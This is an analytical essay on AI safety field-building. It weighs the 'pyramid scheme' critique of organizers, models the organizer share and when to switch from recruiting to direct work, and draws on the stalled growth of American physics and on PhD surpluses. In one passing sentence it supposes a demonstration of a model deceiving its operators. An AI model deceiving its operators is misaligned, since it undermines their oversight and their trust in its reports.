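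The estimate rested on recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood, which had about 100 applicants per place. But that ratio gives the success rate of a single application, and a person can apply to several employers and needs only one offer. A commenter added that the job ads had hardly any firm requirements, which encouraged unqualified people to apply. The commenter also noted that general AI clubs do fine even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The commenter's own group, at Georgia Tech, had more than 35 people in its AI safety course within about a year of starting.

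The writer replied that clubs spend much of their time on activities other than training, and that central programs such as Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which BlueDot grew out of, could get most of the same results with far less work from organizers. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey suggests otherwise, since 82 people named a university group and only five named the online version of that course. The comparison is a little unfair, because the course was new and some student groups taught its curriculum themselves. A survey of success stories also can't show how many club members got nothing for their time, which was the writer's main concern.

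### Organizers who have never done research

*Now What*, the 2026 LessWrong essay that discusses a "pyramid scheme argument", also makes a different criticism. It argues that people should try research before they build the field, because otherwise they lack "skin in the game", a phrase it borrows from Nassim Taleb for bearing the consequences of one's own decisions. When an organizer sends students down a bad path, the students lose a year and the organizer doesn't. Organizers who never feel the effects of their mistakes won't correct them, and those who have never had a research project fail may not know how to advise someone whose project just failed.

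The essay connects this to Thomas Kuhn's account of science. In an established science, people agree on the questions and methods, so a pipeline can simply deliver more people to work on them. The writer thinks AI safety isn't at that stage, and that sending everyone to the same mentors could make the whole field wrong in the same way. To explain why, the essay uses Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, under which the squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If the right answer is 10, guesses of 8 and 12 average 10, while two guesses of 12 average 12, even though every guess is off by 2. The theorem applies to averages of numbers, and research agendas aren't averaged, so it supports the essay only by analogy.

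The writer advises spending six months on some strange research problem, or founding an organization before founding an incubator. The writer cites Principles of Intelligence and the Alignment of Complex Systems Group as examples to follow. Both groups brought in researchers from other disciplines, and could judge those researchers' agendas because the groups did research themselves. The writer discloses working on similar agendas.

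Andy Matuschak, who works on "tools for thought", software meant to help people think, reached a similar view about his own small field. He doubts that a grantmaker could spend much money there, because too few people can credibly make progress. He thinks the field first needs a wave of people who make reliable progress and develop shared practices, and until then he would rather work on his own projects than on the field as a whole. Kidd thinks AI safety is past this point. He lists eight areas where he believes more people could do useful work, including AI control, scalable oversight and governance. If ideas are the bottleneck, he would fund contests and residencies to produce more. 80,000 Hours adds that there is reason to hurry because the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff.

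A commenter on Kidd's post thought that people who understood research well had built all of the most influential AI safety organizations. That supports *Now What*, though the commenter also suspected that great researchers and great builders are often different people. Bergal looks for organizers who are entrepreneurial, sociable or good at operations, and requiring them to do research first would exclude some of them. Weinberg's conference brings together people who disagree about AI, and it's hard to see what six months of research would have added to it. Someone who advises students on research careers has a much stronger reason to have tried research themselves.

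### Who should organize, and where recruits should go

Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people in direct work should do more of the field-building, which would address several of these objections. Newcomers would meet researchers from the start, and their advisers would have had research projects fail. Nobody's salary would depend on the program getting bigger. Greenblatt also thinks direct work and field-building complement each other. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to take part in capacity-building and plans to do a fair amount of it himself. Another forum commenter was pessimistic about dedicated community builders who design institutions for a field from outside. The commenter had found that most such attempts fail and that each failure makes people less willing to try the next one.

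If twenty researchers each spend a tenth of their week teaching, the field gets as much teaching as two full-time organizers would provide but loses two researchers' worth of research. The organizer share, which counts people by their main job, would be lower than if the field had hired two organizers, though the effort spent on field-building would be the same. Part-time teaching also doesn't scale easily, because someone still has to book rooms, read thousands of applications and find housing for the fellows, and researchers' time is better spent on research.

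Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, cares more about where recruits end up than about who trained them. Bergal drew on his comments under her post when she responded to the criticism that capacity-building had helped create the big AI companies. But he also wrote there that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad undermines what the good has achieved.

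When asked how to tell them apart, he offered a rough test. He is suspicious of programs that mostly send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI or to become more powerful themselves. He favors programs that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, with some regard for accuracy. He stressed that no single sentence could capture the whole distinction.

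A fellowship that places most of its graduates in research jobs could still be harmful by this test, if the jobs are at AI companies. Bergal's examples of people doing high-impact work include Wu at OpenAI and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, and both would be at least questionable by Habryka's test. But a program that trained people to explain AI risk to the public might pass even if every graduate became an organizer. Bergal can accept some of this, since she also wants people to judge specific programs and thinks someone can be skeptical of one and excited about another. Habryka said he was fairly confident he could predict which kinds of programs would turn out badly and was happy to register his predictions, but he didn't list any in the thread.

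## How many organizers a growing field needs, and what happens when growth ends

Defenders and critics disagree about whether AI safety has too many organizers, but neither side seems to have worked out how many a growing field needs. The arithmetic below is a reconstruction, and any number without a named source is an assumption.

Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 21 percent a year, slightly slower than the 25 percent Ryan Kidd estimates for AI safety researchers. It has to gain 210 people in a year. If a tenth of its members also leave, it needs 100 more to replace them, so 310 people have to join. If each organizer brings in two people a year, the field needs 155 organizers, about 16 percent of its members.

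To do this for any field, call the organizer share *s*, the yearly growth rate *g*, the fraction of members who leave each year *d*, and the number of people each organizer brings in per year *p*. The share the field needs is then:

*s* = (*g* + *d*) / *p*

A recruit counts toward *p* only if she ends up working in the field and wouldn't have done so without organizers. Someone who takes a course and goes back to her old job doesn't count. With *d* at 10 percent, the formula gives these shares:

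| Growth per year | *p* = 5 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 21% | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 33% | 9% | 22% | 43% |
| 78% | 18% | 44% | 88% |
| 100% | 22% | 55% | impossible |

A field can't double every year if each organizer brings in only one person a year. Even if every member organized full-time, it would grow by 90 percent a year.

The rows for 33 and 78 percent show the slowest and fastest growth rates that Kidd's target for the field might require. If each organizer brings in two people, 44 percent of the field would have to be organizers to sustain the faster rate. The field would only be growing as Kidd had hoped, but a visitor who found nearly half of it recruiting might well suspect a pyramid scheme.

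If organizers leave as often as everyone else, keeping them at 16 percent of the field means that 16 percent of recruits must become organizers. Of the 310 people who join our field of 1,000, about 48 would organize and 262 would do direct work. Some recruits therefore have to become organizers even when the field has excellent reasons to grow.

### Published estimates of how many people leave and join

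Nobody seems to have published *d* or *p* for AI safety as a whole, but estimates exist for effective altruism and for single programs.

Todd's *More empirical data on value drift* (2020) reviews six sets of data on people who stopped engaging with effective altruism and stopped doing work that the movement considers high-impact. One set covers the 69 people on the guest list of a 2014 retreat. Six years later, about ten of them had dropped out, including one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. Todd's overall estimates also count people who merely became less involved. Over five years, he expected the movement to lose 10 percent of its most engaged people, 20 percent of those about as engaged as a typical employee of an effective altruism organization, and 40 percent of those who had pledged donations but did little else. These losses come to about 2, 4 and 10 percent a year.

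Other figures are similar. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports student groups, reported in *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021) that 95.3 percent of conference attendees who worked for effective altruism organizations were still engaged the following year. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* cites a figure of 5.8 percent for Giving What We Can members who stopped donating each year.

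This makes 10 percent look high for people with jobs. But someone who moves from AI safety to pandemic prevention has left AI safety without dropping out by Todd's definition, so the true rate for AI safety could be higher than his. He also expected people to become less likely to leave the longer they stayed, so a field full of recent arrivals should lose people faster. The value of *d* matters little while a field is growing quickly. At 21 percent growth and *p* = 2, halving *d* to 5 percent lowers the required share from 16 to 13 percent.

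The choice of *p* matters much more, and the evidence for it is weaker. In *The recruitment opportunity*, CEA hoped that the best of its paid campus organizers would each help produce around ten people a year for the most impactful roles. It added that allowing for what would have happened anyway would reduce the impact several-fold. If "several-fold" means a factor of four, *p* is 2.5, but this figure rests on a hope about the best organizers, and CEA ended the program in 2022.

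CEA later set a similar target for student groups at ten leading universities. It wanted each group to produce at least eight highly engaged people a year by 2027 (CEA's Groups Team, 2024, *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*). The program had 15 student organizers, most of whom presumably organize part-time, so meeting the target would mean an average of more than five people per organizer a year. But a student can take "significant actions" without getting a job, and may prefer animal welfare to AI safety.

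MATS reports that it trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which makes roughly 90 people a year. Its staff page lists at least 46 people, so that would be about two per employee per year. This is probably too low for the program as it now runs, because it divides a four-year average by today's staff, and MATS had fewer staff in earlier years. MATS now plans three or more cohorts a year with over 100 fellows each. If 80 percent of those fellows found jobs in the field, the figure would be about five. Both figures include fellows who would have found similar jobs without MATS. If that is half of them, *p* is somewhere between one and three. Neither figure counts the time of the mentors, who number more than 50 per cohort.

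*p* could also change as programs expand. In August 2026, a MATS job advertisement, *Recruiting Lead*, described plans to double the team and fill more than 40 positions a year. Unless the number of fellows grows as quickly as the team, there will be fewer fellows per employee.

If BlueDot's seven staff added nearly 100 careers in about five years, their *p* would be nearly three, but the career count depends on 80,000 Hours's guess about how much the courses helped.

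The formula's *p* is the number of people who join the whole field divided by the number of organizers in it. Even perfect figures for each program wouldn't give this number, because several programs can count the same researcher. If four programs with equal numbers of organizers each report four recruits per organizer but are all counting the same people, the true figure is one. With a *p* of one, a field growing at 21 percent would need an organizer share of 31 percent, instead of the 8 percent it would need with a *p* of four. Anyone free to choose *p* can therefore justify almost any share, or call the same share excessive by choosing a higher value.

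### Steady growth needs a steady share

The formula doesn't include the size of the field, so when our field of 1,000 has grown to 10,000, it will still need about 16 percent of its people, or 1,550, to be organizers to keep growing by 21 percent a year. Exponential growth alone therefore can't make that share temporary. The defense needs another premise, and there are several to choose from.

The simplest objection is that growth will slow. With *p* = 2, the field needs an organizer share of 16 percent at its current growth rate, 7.5 percent if growth drops to 5 percent a year, and 5 percent once growth stops. But the actual share will fall to match only if organizers find other work or programs close.

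Organizers might also become more productive. This is the most plausible part of the defense, because some of the work of starting a program only has to be done once. Suppose a field needs 20 people to write its courses and set up its programs, whatever its size. They would make up 20 percent of a field of 100 but only 2 percent of a field of 1,000. AI safety has more than 1,000 people, so one-off work should already account for much less of the organizer share than it once did. It could account for more if AI changes so fast that courses need constant rewriting.

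Faster training would also reduce the share of organizers the field needs. At 21 percent growth, if recruits take three years to start working, today's organizers have to supply a field that will be 77 percent larger. With *p* = 2, the required share is then 27 percent. If training takes nine months, the most that Kairos now expects for its most promising participants, the share is 18 percent. A field that achieved this for everyone could manage with noticeably fewer organizers, but the share would fall only once and then stay at its new level.

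Finally, people may arrive without anyone recruiting them. If such people add 10 percent to the field each year, organizers have to add only 21 percent instead of 31, and the organizers' share of the field drops from 16 to about 11 percent. Two of MATS's research managers, who now help train others, came to AI safety more or less this way. One became interested after hearing the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton speak in 2024, and the other after reading *AI 2027*, although 80,000 Hours would count the latter as field-building. Wildeford similarly observed that GiveWell attracted donors through its research. But people who arrive by themselves may still need a fellowship, so public interest in AI could reduce the need for recruiters much more than the need for teachers.

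### Why fast-growing fields are full of newcomers

Any field that grows quickly has many beginners, which can make it look like a pyramid scheme. At a conference where half of the guests joined the field recently, many are still taking courses or looking for work, and few have done anything that an outsider would recognize as reducing AI risk.

If a field grows by 21 percent a year and nobody leaves, it becomes 1.77 times larger in three years, and 44 percent of its members have joined in that time. If a tenth of the members leave each year and the field still grows at the same rate, newcomers have to replace them as well, and their share rises to 59 percent. In a field that doubles every year and loses nobody, newcomers make up 88 percent after three years.

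The last layer of a pyramid scheme is large for the same reason. The people in that layer are stuck, but newcomers to a research field may just be in their first year. To find out whether these newcomers are stuck too, you would have to check what they are doing a few years later.

Growth does make it harder to teach newcomers well. At 21 percent a year with no departures, the field has about 13 people with more than three years' experience for every 10 newcomers. If it doubles every year, it has seven newcomers for every experienced person. A fast-growing field could therefore have too few mentors even if it had plenty of organizers.

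Science as a whole has grown exponentially for centuries. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, an expanded edition of a 1963 book, the historian Derek de Solla Price observed that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive. Price measured the size of science by the number of journals ever founded, which had grown tenfold every 50 years, doubling about every 15. If scientists live for 45 years after starting work, science doubles three times in that period, and seven in eight of all scientists who have ever lived, or about 88 percent, are still alive.

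### What happened when American physics stopped growing

No one who wrote about the growth of science discussed AI safety recruiting, so this comparison is also a reconstruction. It is useful because science had a training system suited to exponential growth, and in some places that growth stopped.

Price (1965) attributed the exponential growth of science to "the ability of old science to breed new". But he didn't think it could continue. He calculated that if it did, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" in less than a century (quoted in Today in Science History). He expected growth to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and levels off as it approaches a limit.

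Science is still growing worldwide, with no limit in sight. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, note that research kept expanding long after Price expected it to run short of money and talent. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, say that the scientific literature doubles every 12 years and that 80 to 90 percent of all scientists are still alive. Papers and people needn't grow at the same rate, but Price clearly expected the slowdown too soon. Knowing that growth follows an S-curve isn't enough to predict when it will slow, and a defender of AI safety recruiting who says that growth must end someday hasn't said whether "temporary" means five years or fifty.

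In American physics, however, growth stopped quite suddenly. In his lecture *The Big Crunch* (1994), the physicist David Goodstein counted the physics PhDs that American universities awarded each year. There were about 10 in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. Had the trend continued, there would have been 10,000 a year by the time he spoke. Instead the number had hovered around 1,000 since 1970, and according to *Expansion, and contraction* (2007), it was still at that level 13 years after the lecture.

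According to Goodstein, young PhDs could choose among excellent jobs between 1950 and 1970 because universities, companies and government laboratories were all expanding. After 1970 jobs became scarce, but professors went on training students much as before. The average professor at a research university still produced about 15 PhDs over a career. In a system that isn't growing, only one of them can take over the professor's job. The others had also trained to be research professors, since that was what an American PhD prepared people for.

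*Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) explains how a pause in growth could do so much damage when nobody was dismissing professors. In its model of university hiring, some openings replace people who leave and others come from universities adding positions. When growth ends, the openings from added positions disappear.

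Suppose there are 100 professors, and each trains 15 PhDs over a 30-year career, the length Goodstein gives. Together they produce 50 PhDs a year, and about three professors retire each year. If the number of professors grows by 6 percent a year, roughly the rate at which physics PhDs increased between 1930 and 1970, there are about nine openings a year, so nearly one PhD in five can become a professor. If growth stops, only the three openings from retirement are left, and the odds fall to one in fifteen, even though nobody has lost a job and the professors are training as many students as before.

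The same thing would happen to our field of 1,000 people with its 155 organizers. While it grows by 21 percent a year, it has room for 310 recruits a year. If donors and employers stop adding jobs, it has room for only 100. If the organizers kept training 310, 210 of them wouldn't find jobs in the field each year. To match the jobs available, the field would have to cut back to 50 organizers, and somebody would have to decide which programs to close. If all 155 organizers stayed, *p* would fall below one recruit per organizer per year, because it doesn't count trainees without jobs. A critic could easily blame this on bad organizing when the cause was a shortage of jobs.

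American universities didn't cut back much. Goodstein says the best American students noticed the problem and became less likely to go to graduate school, and students from other countries took their places. More PhDs also took temporary research positions as postdocs, which he calls a "holding tank" where young researchers could put off the problem for three to six years or more. Both changes let universities carry on as if growth had continued. The number of academic researchers doubled between 1970 and 1994, as did federal research funding, but that is only about 3 percent growth a year. On the figures above, it would have made room for about one PhD in eight.

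Goodstein thought other habits had also depended on growth. Peer review works well when referees only have to judge whether research is valid. Once money is short, referees compete for the same grants as the people they judge, and he expected more of them to abuse their anonymity. He also complained that professors now spent their time raising funds instead of teaching and doing research.

He also disliked the word "pipeline", which AI safety's field-builders use constantly. If science education were a leaky pipeline, fixing the leaks would only produce many more PhDs without jobs. A pipeline's output also depends on how many students enter it, whereas the number of new scientists had grown in proportion to the number of existing scientists, because it takes scientists to spot future ones. He preferred to compare the system to mining, with teachers sorting through many students to find the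 few who might become their peers. The formula for the organizer share similarly assumes that recruits are proportional to organizers, so it would fit AI safety badly if the number of newcomers depended mainly on how many people were worried about AI.

### How many successors each professor trains

Goodstein's figure of 15 was approximate. Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, made the idea more precise by borrowing R0 from epidemiology, where it is the average number of people one infected person infects. For universities, they defined R0 as the number of new PhDs a professor produces over a career. At an R0 of one, professors replace themselves. In American engineering it was 7.8, so if the number of academic positions stays constant, only about 13 percent of PhDs can get one.

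Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's new PhDs by the number of professors and multiplied by a career of 20 years. The average was 8.1 PhDs per professor over a career, close to the earlier result. Goodstein assumed a longer career, but the annual rates are similar, at about 0.5 PhDs per professor for him and 0.4 for Roy and colleagues. A PhD's chance of a permanent academic career fell from 18.5 percent in 2006 to 10.9 percent in 2014 and has since stayed between 11 and 12 percent, so most PhDs must do something else.

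These figures, like estimates of the organizer share, depend on classification. Some universities report their environmental engineers under a joint heading with civil engineering. Environmental engineering looks like the most crowded discipline when counted separately, with an R0 of 17.3, but Roy and colleagues got 6.3 when they combined the two categories.

A high R0 isn't necessarily a sign of failure. An article in Discover objected that the 2013 calculation treats every PhD as a would-be professor, although many want to leave academic research. The number of PhDs per professor could therefore be well above one without anyone being disappointed. Roy and colleagues cite a survey that supports the point about career plans, in which fewer than half of 3,253 graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. But even if only half of engineering PhDs want to be professors, there are still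 about four candidates for each position.

*A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) found that R0 had risen over time and estimated that there was one tenure-track position for every 6.3 PhDs. The paper used this to explain the rapid increase in postdocs, who were filling what Goodstein called the holding tank.

The life sciences were eventually accused of being a pyramid scheme too. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* describes a magazine article in which Beryl Lieff Benderly accused the scientific establishment of exploiting young researchers in a "Ponzi" scheme. Most of the roughly 200 online commenters were similarly bitter, and one unemployed PhD called the system "indentured servitude". A minority replied that people with life science PhDs rarely lack work, though it may not be academic.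 A Research Council report had recommended "restraint" in the growth of graduate programs as early as 1998, but knowing about the surplus of PhDs evidently wasn't enough to end it.

### Where the comparison with AI safety is weak

The biggest difference from academia is that most people who go through AI safety training aren't trying to get their trainer's job. An engineering professor trains people who may want to be professors too, so each additional student adds to the competition for those jobs. A MATS fellow usually wants to do research at a company, a government institute or a nonprofit, which can all hire without MATS growing. By the universities' measure, AI safety organizers would look far worse than professors, since one who brings in two people a year for ten years has an R0 of 20. But that would be a problem only if there weren't enough direct work for those 20 people.

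Professors also combine research with teaching, as Ryan Greenblatt would like more people in AI safety to do. A physics department might have almost no organizers, counted by main job, and still train 15 people for every vacancy. So a low share of organizers wouldn't protect AI safety from a surplus of trainees, and moving the teaching from organizers to researchers could hide the problem.

Training should be easier to cut back in AI safety than in academia. A fellowship lasts 12 weeks while a PhD takes years, so a program that overestimates the number of jobs can shrink before it has trained many more people, and those who don't find jobs have lost less time. Organizers don't have tenure, and their grants run out. A funder as dominant as Coefficient Giving could reduce training across much of the field within a couple of years. It is less clear that it would, because the staff who would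 have to recommend the cuts are responsible for bringing more people in.

AI safety may also have less need to reach a steady state. Goodstein thought that doubling the research budget would solve nothing, because science would grow for a few more years and then face the same shortage. If AI safety grows at 21 percent a year, doubling the number of jobs would delay a shortage by only about three and a half years. A delay that short was of little use to physicists, who hoped their field would continue indefinitely, but someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within three or four years could reasonably think it was long enough.

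## When a field should turn from recruiting to direct work

How long a field should keep recruiting depends on how much time its members think they have. If dangerous AI systems arrive in three years, someone who joins today will spend part of that time in training and have perhaps two years to do useful work. If they arrive in thirty years, the same recruit has a career ahead of her and can bring in others too. People in effective altruism argued about this for a decade before the dispute reached AI safety's training programs.

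### The haste consideration

In *The haste consideration*, a post for 80,000 Hours, Matt Wage (2012) made the best-known case for recruiting early. He thought most people, if they were strategic, could turn somebody at least as effective as themselves into an effective altruist in less than two years. He then compared two lives. In one, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then do as much good as you can. In the other, you spend the two years persuading such a person, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and then you stop. The second life does at least as much good, because your recruit does at least as much as you would have done.

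Many people objected that in the first life you might go on to persuade ten others. Wage answered that your recruit, who is at least as good as you, would then do something at least as good. He concluded that the next two years could plausibly matter more than the rest of your life, provided you spend them on something at least as good as recruiting. He also considered years of study with nothing altruistic in them a major drawback of a career.

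The argument becomes a problem when people repeat it. After two years you and your recruit face the same choice, and by the same reasoning you should both recruit for two more. After ten years there are 32 of you and nobody has done any direct work. Wage didn't recommend this, but his argument has no stopping point. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, thought it obvious that building a movement can't always be better than direct work, but found it hard to say how to compare the two.

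In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work benefit from being done early. Early work can set a field's course or help the field grow, and some problems need an early start because they take many steps that must be done in order. But people can see more clearly what would help when the danger is close. Ord recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade. That decade ended in 2024, only three years after BlueDot's first reading groups, so AI safety did much of its field-building late in the period Ord had in mind.

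### Why the haste consideration lost support

Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey claimed in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in effective altruism seemed to believe Wage's argument any more. His main reason was that growth levels off. The movement had grown by more than 50 percent a year around 2010 but by about 10 percent a year from 2018 to 2020, and he had seen similar patterns in AI safety. If a movement eventually reaches everyone who is likely to join, an early recruit only helps it reach its full size sooner.

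Reaching the same size sooner can still be worth a lot. In the field of 1,000 people that gains 210 a year, one extra member puts growth about 1.7 days ahead of schedule, if members do all the recruiting and she recruits as well as the rest. If the field levels off at 10,000, it in effect trades 1.7 days of work at its present size for 1.7 days at its full size, a gain of about 43 person-years. If it levels off at 2,000, the gain is less than five. Carey's objection is therefore strong for a field near its limit and fairly weak for one far below it, and nobody knows where AI safety's limit is.

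Carey also found that recruiting gets harder the more of it a person does, because close friends are easier to persuade than other friends, who are easier than friends of friends. He thought his recruiting at university might have done much more good than his direct work, but that his later efforts had done less. His rough advice was that some students should spend about a month of full-time effort on recruiting and others a year. He was most worried about top students, who might do better to prepare for careers as academics or policymakers.

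Carey's remaining complaint was that recruits don't change their minds when the movement does. A commenter replied that this was a point in favor of recruiting. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work on one problem, and you later decide that another problem is ten times as important. If only a quarter of your recruits' effort moves with you, you still get six months of work on the better problem, which is worth five years on the old one. Carey said this had changed his view a lot, but he still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because recruiters harden their own opinions and lose time they could have spent thinking.

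### A model of a patient movement

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, by Nuño Sempere and Philip Trammell (2021), is the most developed mathematical treatment. It models a movement that has a stock of people and a stock of money. People can do direct work, recruit, or earn money to donate. The movement can invest its money, spend it on direct work or recruiting, and, in one version of the model, hire outsiders. Some members leave every year. Each extra unit of direct work does less good than the one before, and a parameter, η, sets how quickly the benefit falls.

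Their main result is for a movement that is "patient", which means that

δ < *r* − γη

Here *r* is the return on investments and γ is the growth rate of labor productivity. The discount rate, δ, combines any preference for doing good now with the yearly risk that the movement loses its money or its values, or that an existential catastrophe occurs. If investments return 5 percent, productivity grows by 2 percent and η is 1 (all invented figures), δ has to be below 3 percent.

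In this model, a patient movement's membership eventually stops growing, and the shares of members who recruit and who do direct work become constant. Its money keeps growing, and nearly all its spending ends up going to one of the two activities. If that activity is recruiting, the movement enters what Sempere and Trammell call a "Ponzi-esque" state. It has so much money and so few people that the best way to get more direct workers is to spend almost everything on recruiting. Its budget alone would make it look like a pyramid scheme, even though a constant share of its members still does direct work.

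In the model, the only activity that a maturing movement phases out is earning to give (working for money in order to donate it), which can make sense early on, when money is short. The model shows no similar shift away from recruiting, so it gives little support to the claim that a large share of organizers is temporary.

Several of the results depend on how much harder recruiting gets as the movement grows. Sempere explained in the comments that membership levels off because returns to recruiting fall steeply in the model. If every organizer could always recruit one person a year, as in the formula for the organizer share, the movement could keep growing. Another commenter, Charles He, doubted that very long-run results applied to a movement that was then about 12 years old.

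Michael Dickens objected that money can leave a movement just as people can, for instance when a donor loses interest. Trammell agreed that allowing for this would make it more plausible that effective altruism was impatient. Many people in AI safety are impatient by this definition anyway. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every year has a δ of at least 10 percent, far above the 3 percent limit in the example. The model also doesn't account for how a movement could lower δ by making catastrophe less likely, as AI safety aims to do.

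### Recruiting toward a known end date

A much simpler model fits a field that expects to run out of time. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody in the dispute over AI safety seems to have proposed it. Suppose everyone knows that direct work will stop mattering in *T* years, because by then AI is either safe or out of control. People are equally good at everything and never leave. Each full-time organizer adds *p* people a year, and the recruits can start at once.

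After *t* years, a new recruit has *T* − *t* years left. An organizer who carries on for one more month gives up a month of direct work and brings in *p*/12 people, who can together do *p*(*T* − *t*) months of it. She should therefore go on recruiting as long as

*p*(*T* − *t*) > 1

If a recruiter brings in *p* people per year, she adds more direct work by recruiting than by doing the work herself until 1/*p* years before the end. Recruiting is worth even more earlier on, because her recruits can recruit others too. The field gets the most direct work if everyone recruits until that point and then switches to direct work.

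If a field starts with one founder and has ten years, and each organizer adds one person every two years (*p* = 0.5), the switch should come at year 8, two years before the end. By then the field has grown to *e*⁴, or about 55 people, who do 109 person-years of direct work in the remaining two years. The table compares this with other plans and shows what happens if the end comes unexpectedly at year 6.

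| Plan | Direct work if the end comes at year 10 | If it comes at year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit until year 8, then switch | 109 person-years | 0 |
| Recruit until year 4, then switch | 44 | 15 |
| Split everyone's time evenly throughout | 22 | 7 |
| Never recruit | 10 | 6 |

Recruiting first does far better than the alternatives if the predicted end date is right, but it produces no direct work if the end comes before the switch. Recruiting until year 4 and then switching to direct work does about twice as well as splitting effort evenly between the two, whichever date is correct, because the recruiting happens when recruits have the most time left.

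If the two dates are equally likely, waiting until year 8 still produces more direct work on average, about 55 person-years against 30. But it also carries a 50% chance that nobody ever does any direct work. The average is a poor guide here because each of the first few researchers on a neglected problem probably achieves more than the fiftieth.

The average is an even worse guide when there is no latest possible date. Suppose the end could come at any time, with a constant risk of about 10 percent a year. A founder who never recruits can expect to do 10 person-years of direct work. Recruiting for five years before switching raises the expected total to 74, and recruiting for ten raises it to 546. Each postponement raises the average, but it also raises the chance that the end comes before any direct work has begun, from 39 percent after five years to 63 percent after ten. A field that always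 chose the higher average would never switch, even if its arithmetic were correct, and this is the flaw in repeating Wage's argument.

### How the answer changes with more realistic people

New recruits usually need training. If training takes a year, the field in the example should stop recruiting three years before the end instead of two. People also leave, but if a tenth of them leave each year, that alone moves the stopping point only from two years before the end to about 2.2.

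Switching is a bigger problem, because an organizer may not be able to start research immediately, and 55 people would all need jobs at once. If everyone switches to direct work at year 8 but takes a year to retrain, the field loses half of its direct work. Jeff Kaufman doubted that a movement could grow first and start helping people later, so he would presumably expect worse.

But the field can do well even if no organizer ever changes jobs. Every recruit should then become an organizer until four years before the end, and every later recruit should go straight into direct work. This yields about 80 person-years of direct work, compared with 109 if everyone can switch instantly. By year 10 the field has about 20 organizers and 40 direct workers, so the organizer share has fallen from 100 percent to a third. The important change is that newcomers stop following their recruiters into organizing,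 and the field has to arrange this twice as far ahead of the end as it would if everyone could switch.

People with different abilities should stop recruiting at different times. If the founder is twice as good at research as anyone she recruits, and no better at recruiting, she should switch to research after about six and a half years, while the others should keep recruiting until year 8. This agrees with Carey's advice to top students. It is harder to reconcile with Bergal's view that many people whom research organizations are about to hire should build capacity instead, unless those people are also much better than average at organizing.

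Direct work can also attract people. In a comment on the paper by Sempere and Trammell, Daniel Eth suggested that a movement would recruit better if people saw it doing valuable things, and that AI safety would draw more people if it seemed to be making real headway. Sempere doubted that doing twice as much good would impress outsiders much more. Eth replied that curing malaria would impress them more than trying and failing to cure it. Ben Todd proposed counting work as recruiting if its main benefit is attracting people, even if it looks like direct work.

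If each direct worker in the example draws in half as many people as an organizer, the field should turn to direct work about 2.8 years before the end instead of 2. If direct workers draw in as many people as organizers, there is no reason to have organizers. AI safety is presumably somewhere in between. A striking demonstration that a model deceives its operators may bring in more researchers than a year of student dinners, but most research papers don't.

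### Short and long AI timelines

People who work on AI safety disagree about *T*, which they call their timeline. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. The commenter thought that perhaps half of those who start serious work or study in AI safety within the next year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability", and so would already give less priority to the early stages of the pipeline.

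When someone asked whether timelines favor direct work, Bergal replied that they counted somewhat against programs for high school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so she thought most capacity-building would still look very good even on very short timelines. Another commenter added that some high school students also do useful work in less than a year.

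The switching rule gives a rough check on both claims. Someone who joins in October 2026 and trains for a year would have about 14 months to work before the end of 2028. An organizer would need to add at least 0.9 people a year who wouldn't otherwise have come. The rough range for MATS was one to three, so its staff would exceed this minimum, though only barely at the low end. If half of the recruits are useless, the minimum rises to about 1.7, in the middle of that range. "Very good" therefore seems too strong for a program with average results, and a program not yet founded would do worse, since it would spend some of the remaining time hiring staff and finding mentors.

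With ten years left, the same organizer would have to add only one person every nine years, or two if half of them are useless. Almost any working program would meet that threshold. So two people can agree on everything about MATS and BlueDot, including the share of recruits who will fall behind, and still disagree about whether to expand them because one expects the deadline in 2028 and the other in 2036.

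Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence about when AI will transform the world to be confident in either date, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates, especially when they decide as a group which kinds of work to support. The table shows why it helps to decide as a group. If one founder's group recruits until year 4 and another's until year 8, together they do about 150 person-years of direct work if the end comes at year 10, and 15 if it comes at year 6. If everyone in both groups had split their time evenly between recruiting and direct work, they would have done about 45 and 14. A field can hedge much better by having some people plan for a late date and others for an early one than by asking everyone to divide their time.

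This makes it hard to judge a single organization by the rule. A student group that teaches first-years is a reasonable bet on a late date, though it would look foolish to someone certain of 2028. A funder needs to know how much of the field is betting on each date. Coefficient Giving could probably work this out for its own grants, since it funds so many of the programs.

### Training people for research that AI may take over

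The commenter who expected half of new entrants to fall behind was talking about research. Someone in the same discussion replied that this didn't matter much, because very little of the good that people in AI safety do comes from their research. In this person's view, most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk, and some comes from building tools or using AI systems to help countries and companies coordinate. They also thought most current alignment work was useless, but added that this is true of most work in any field.

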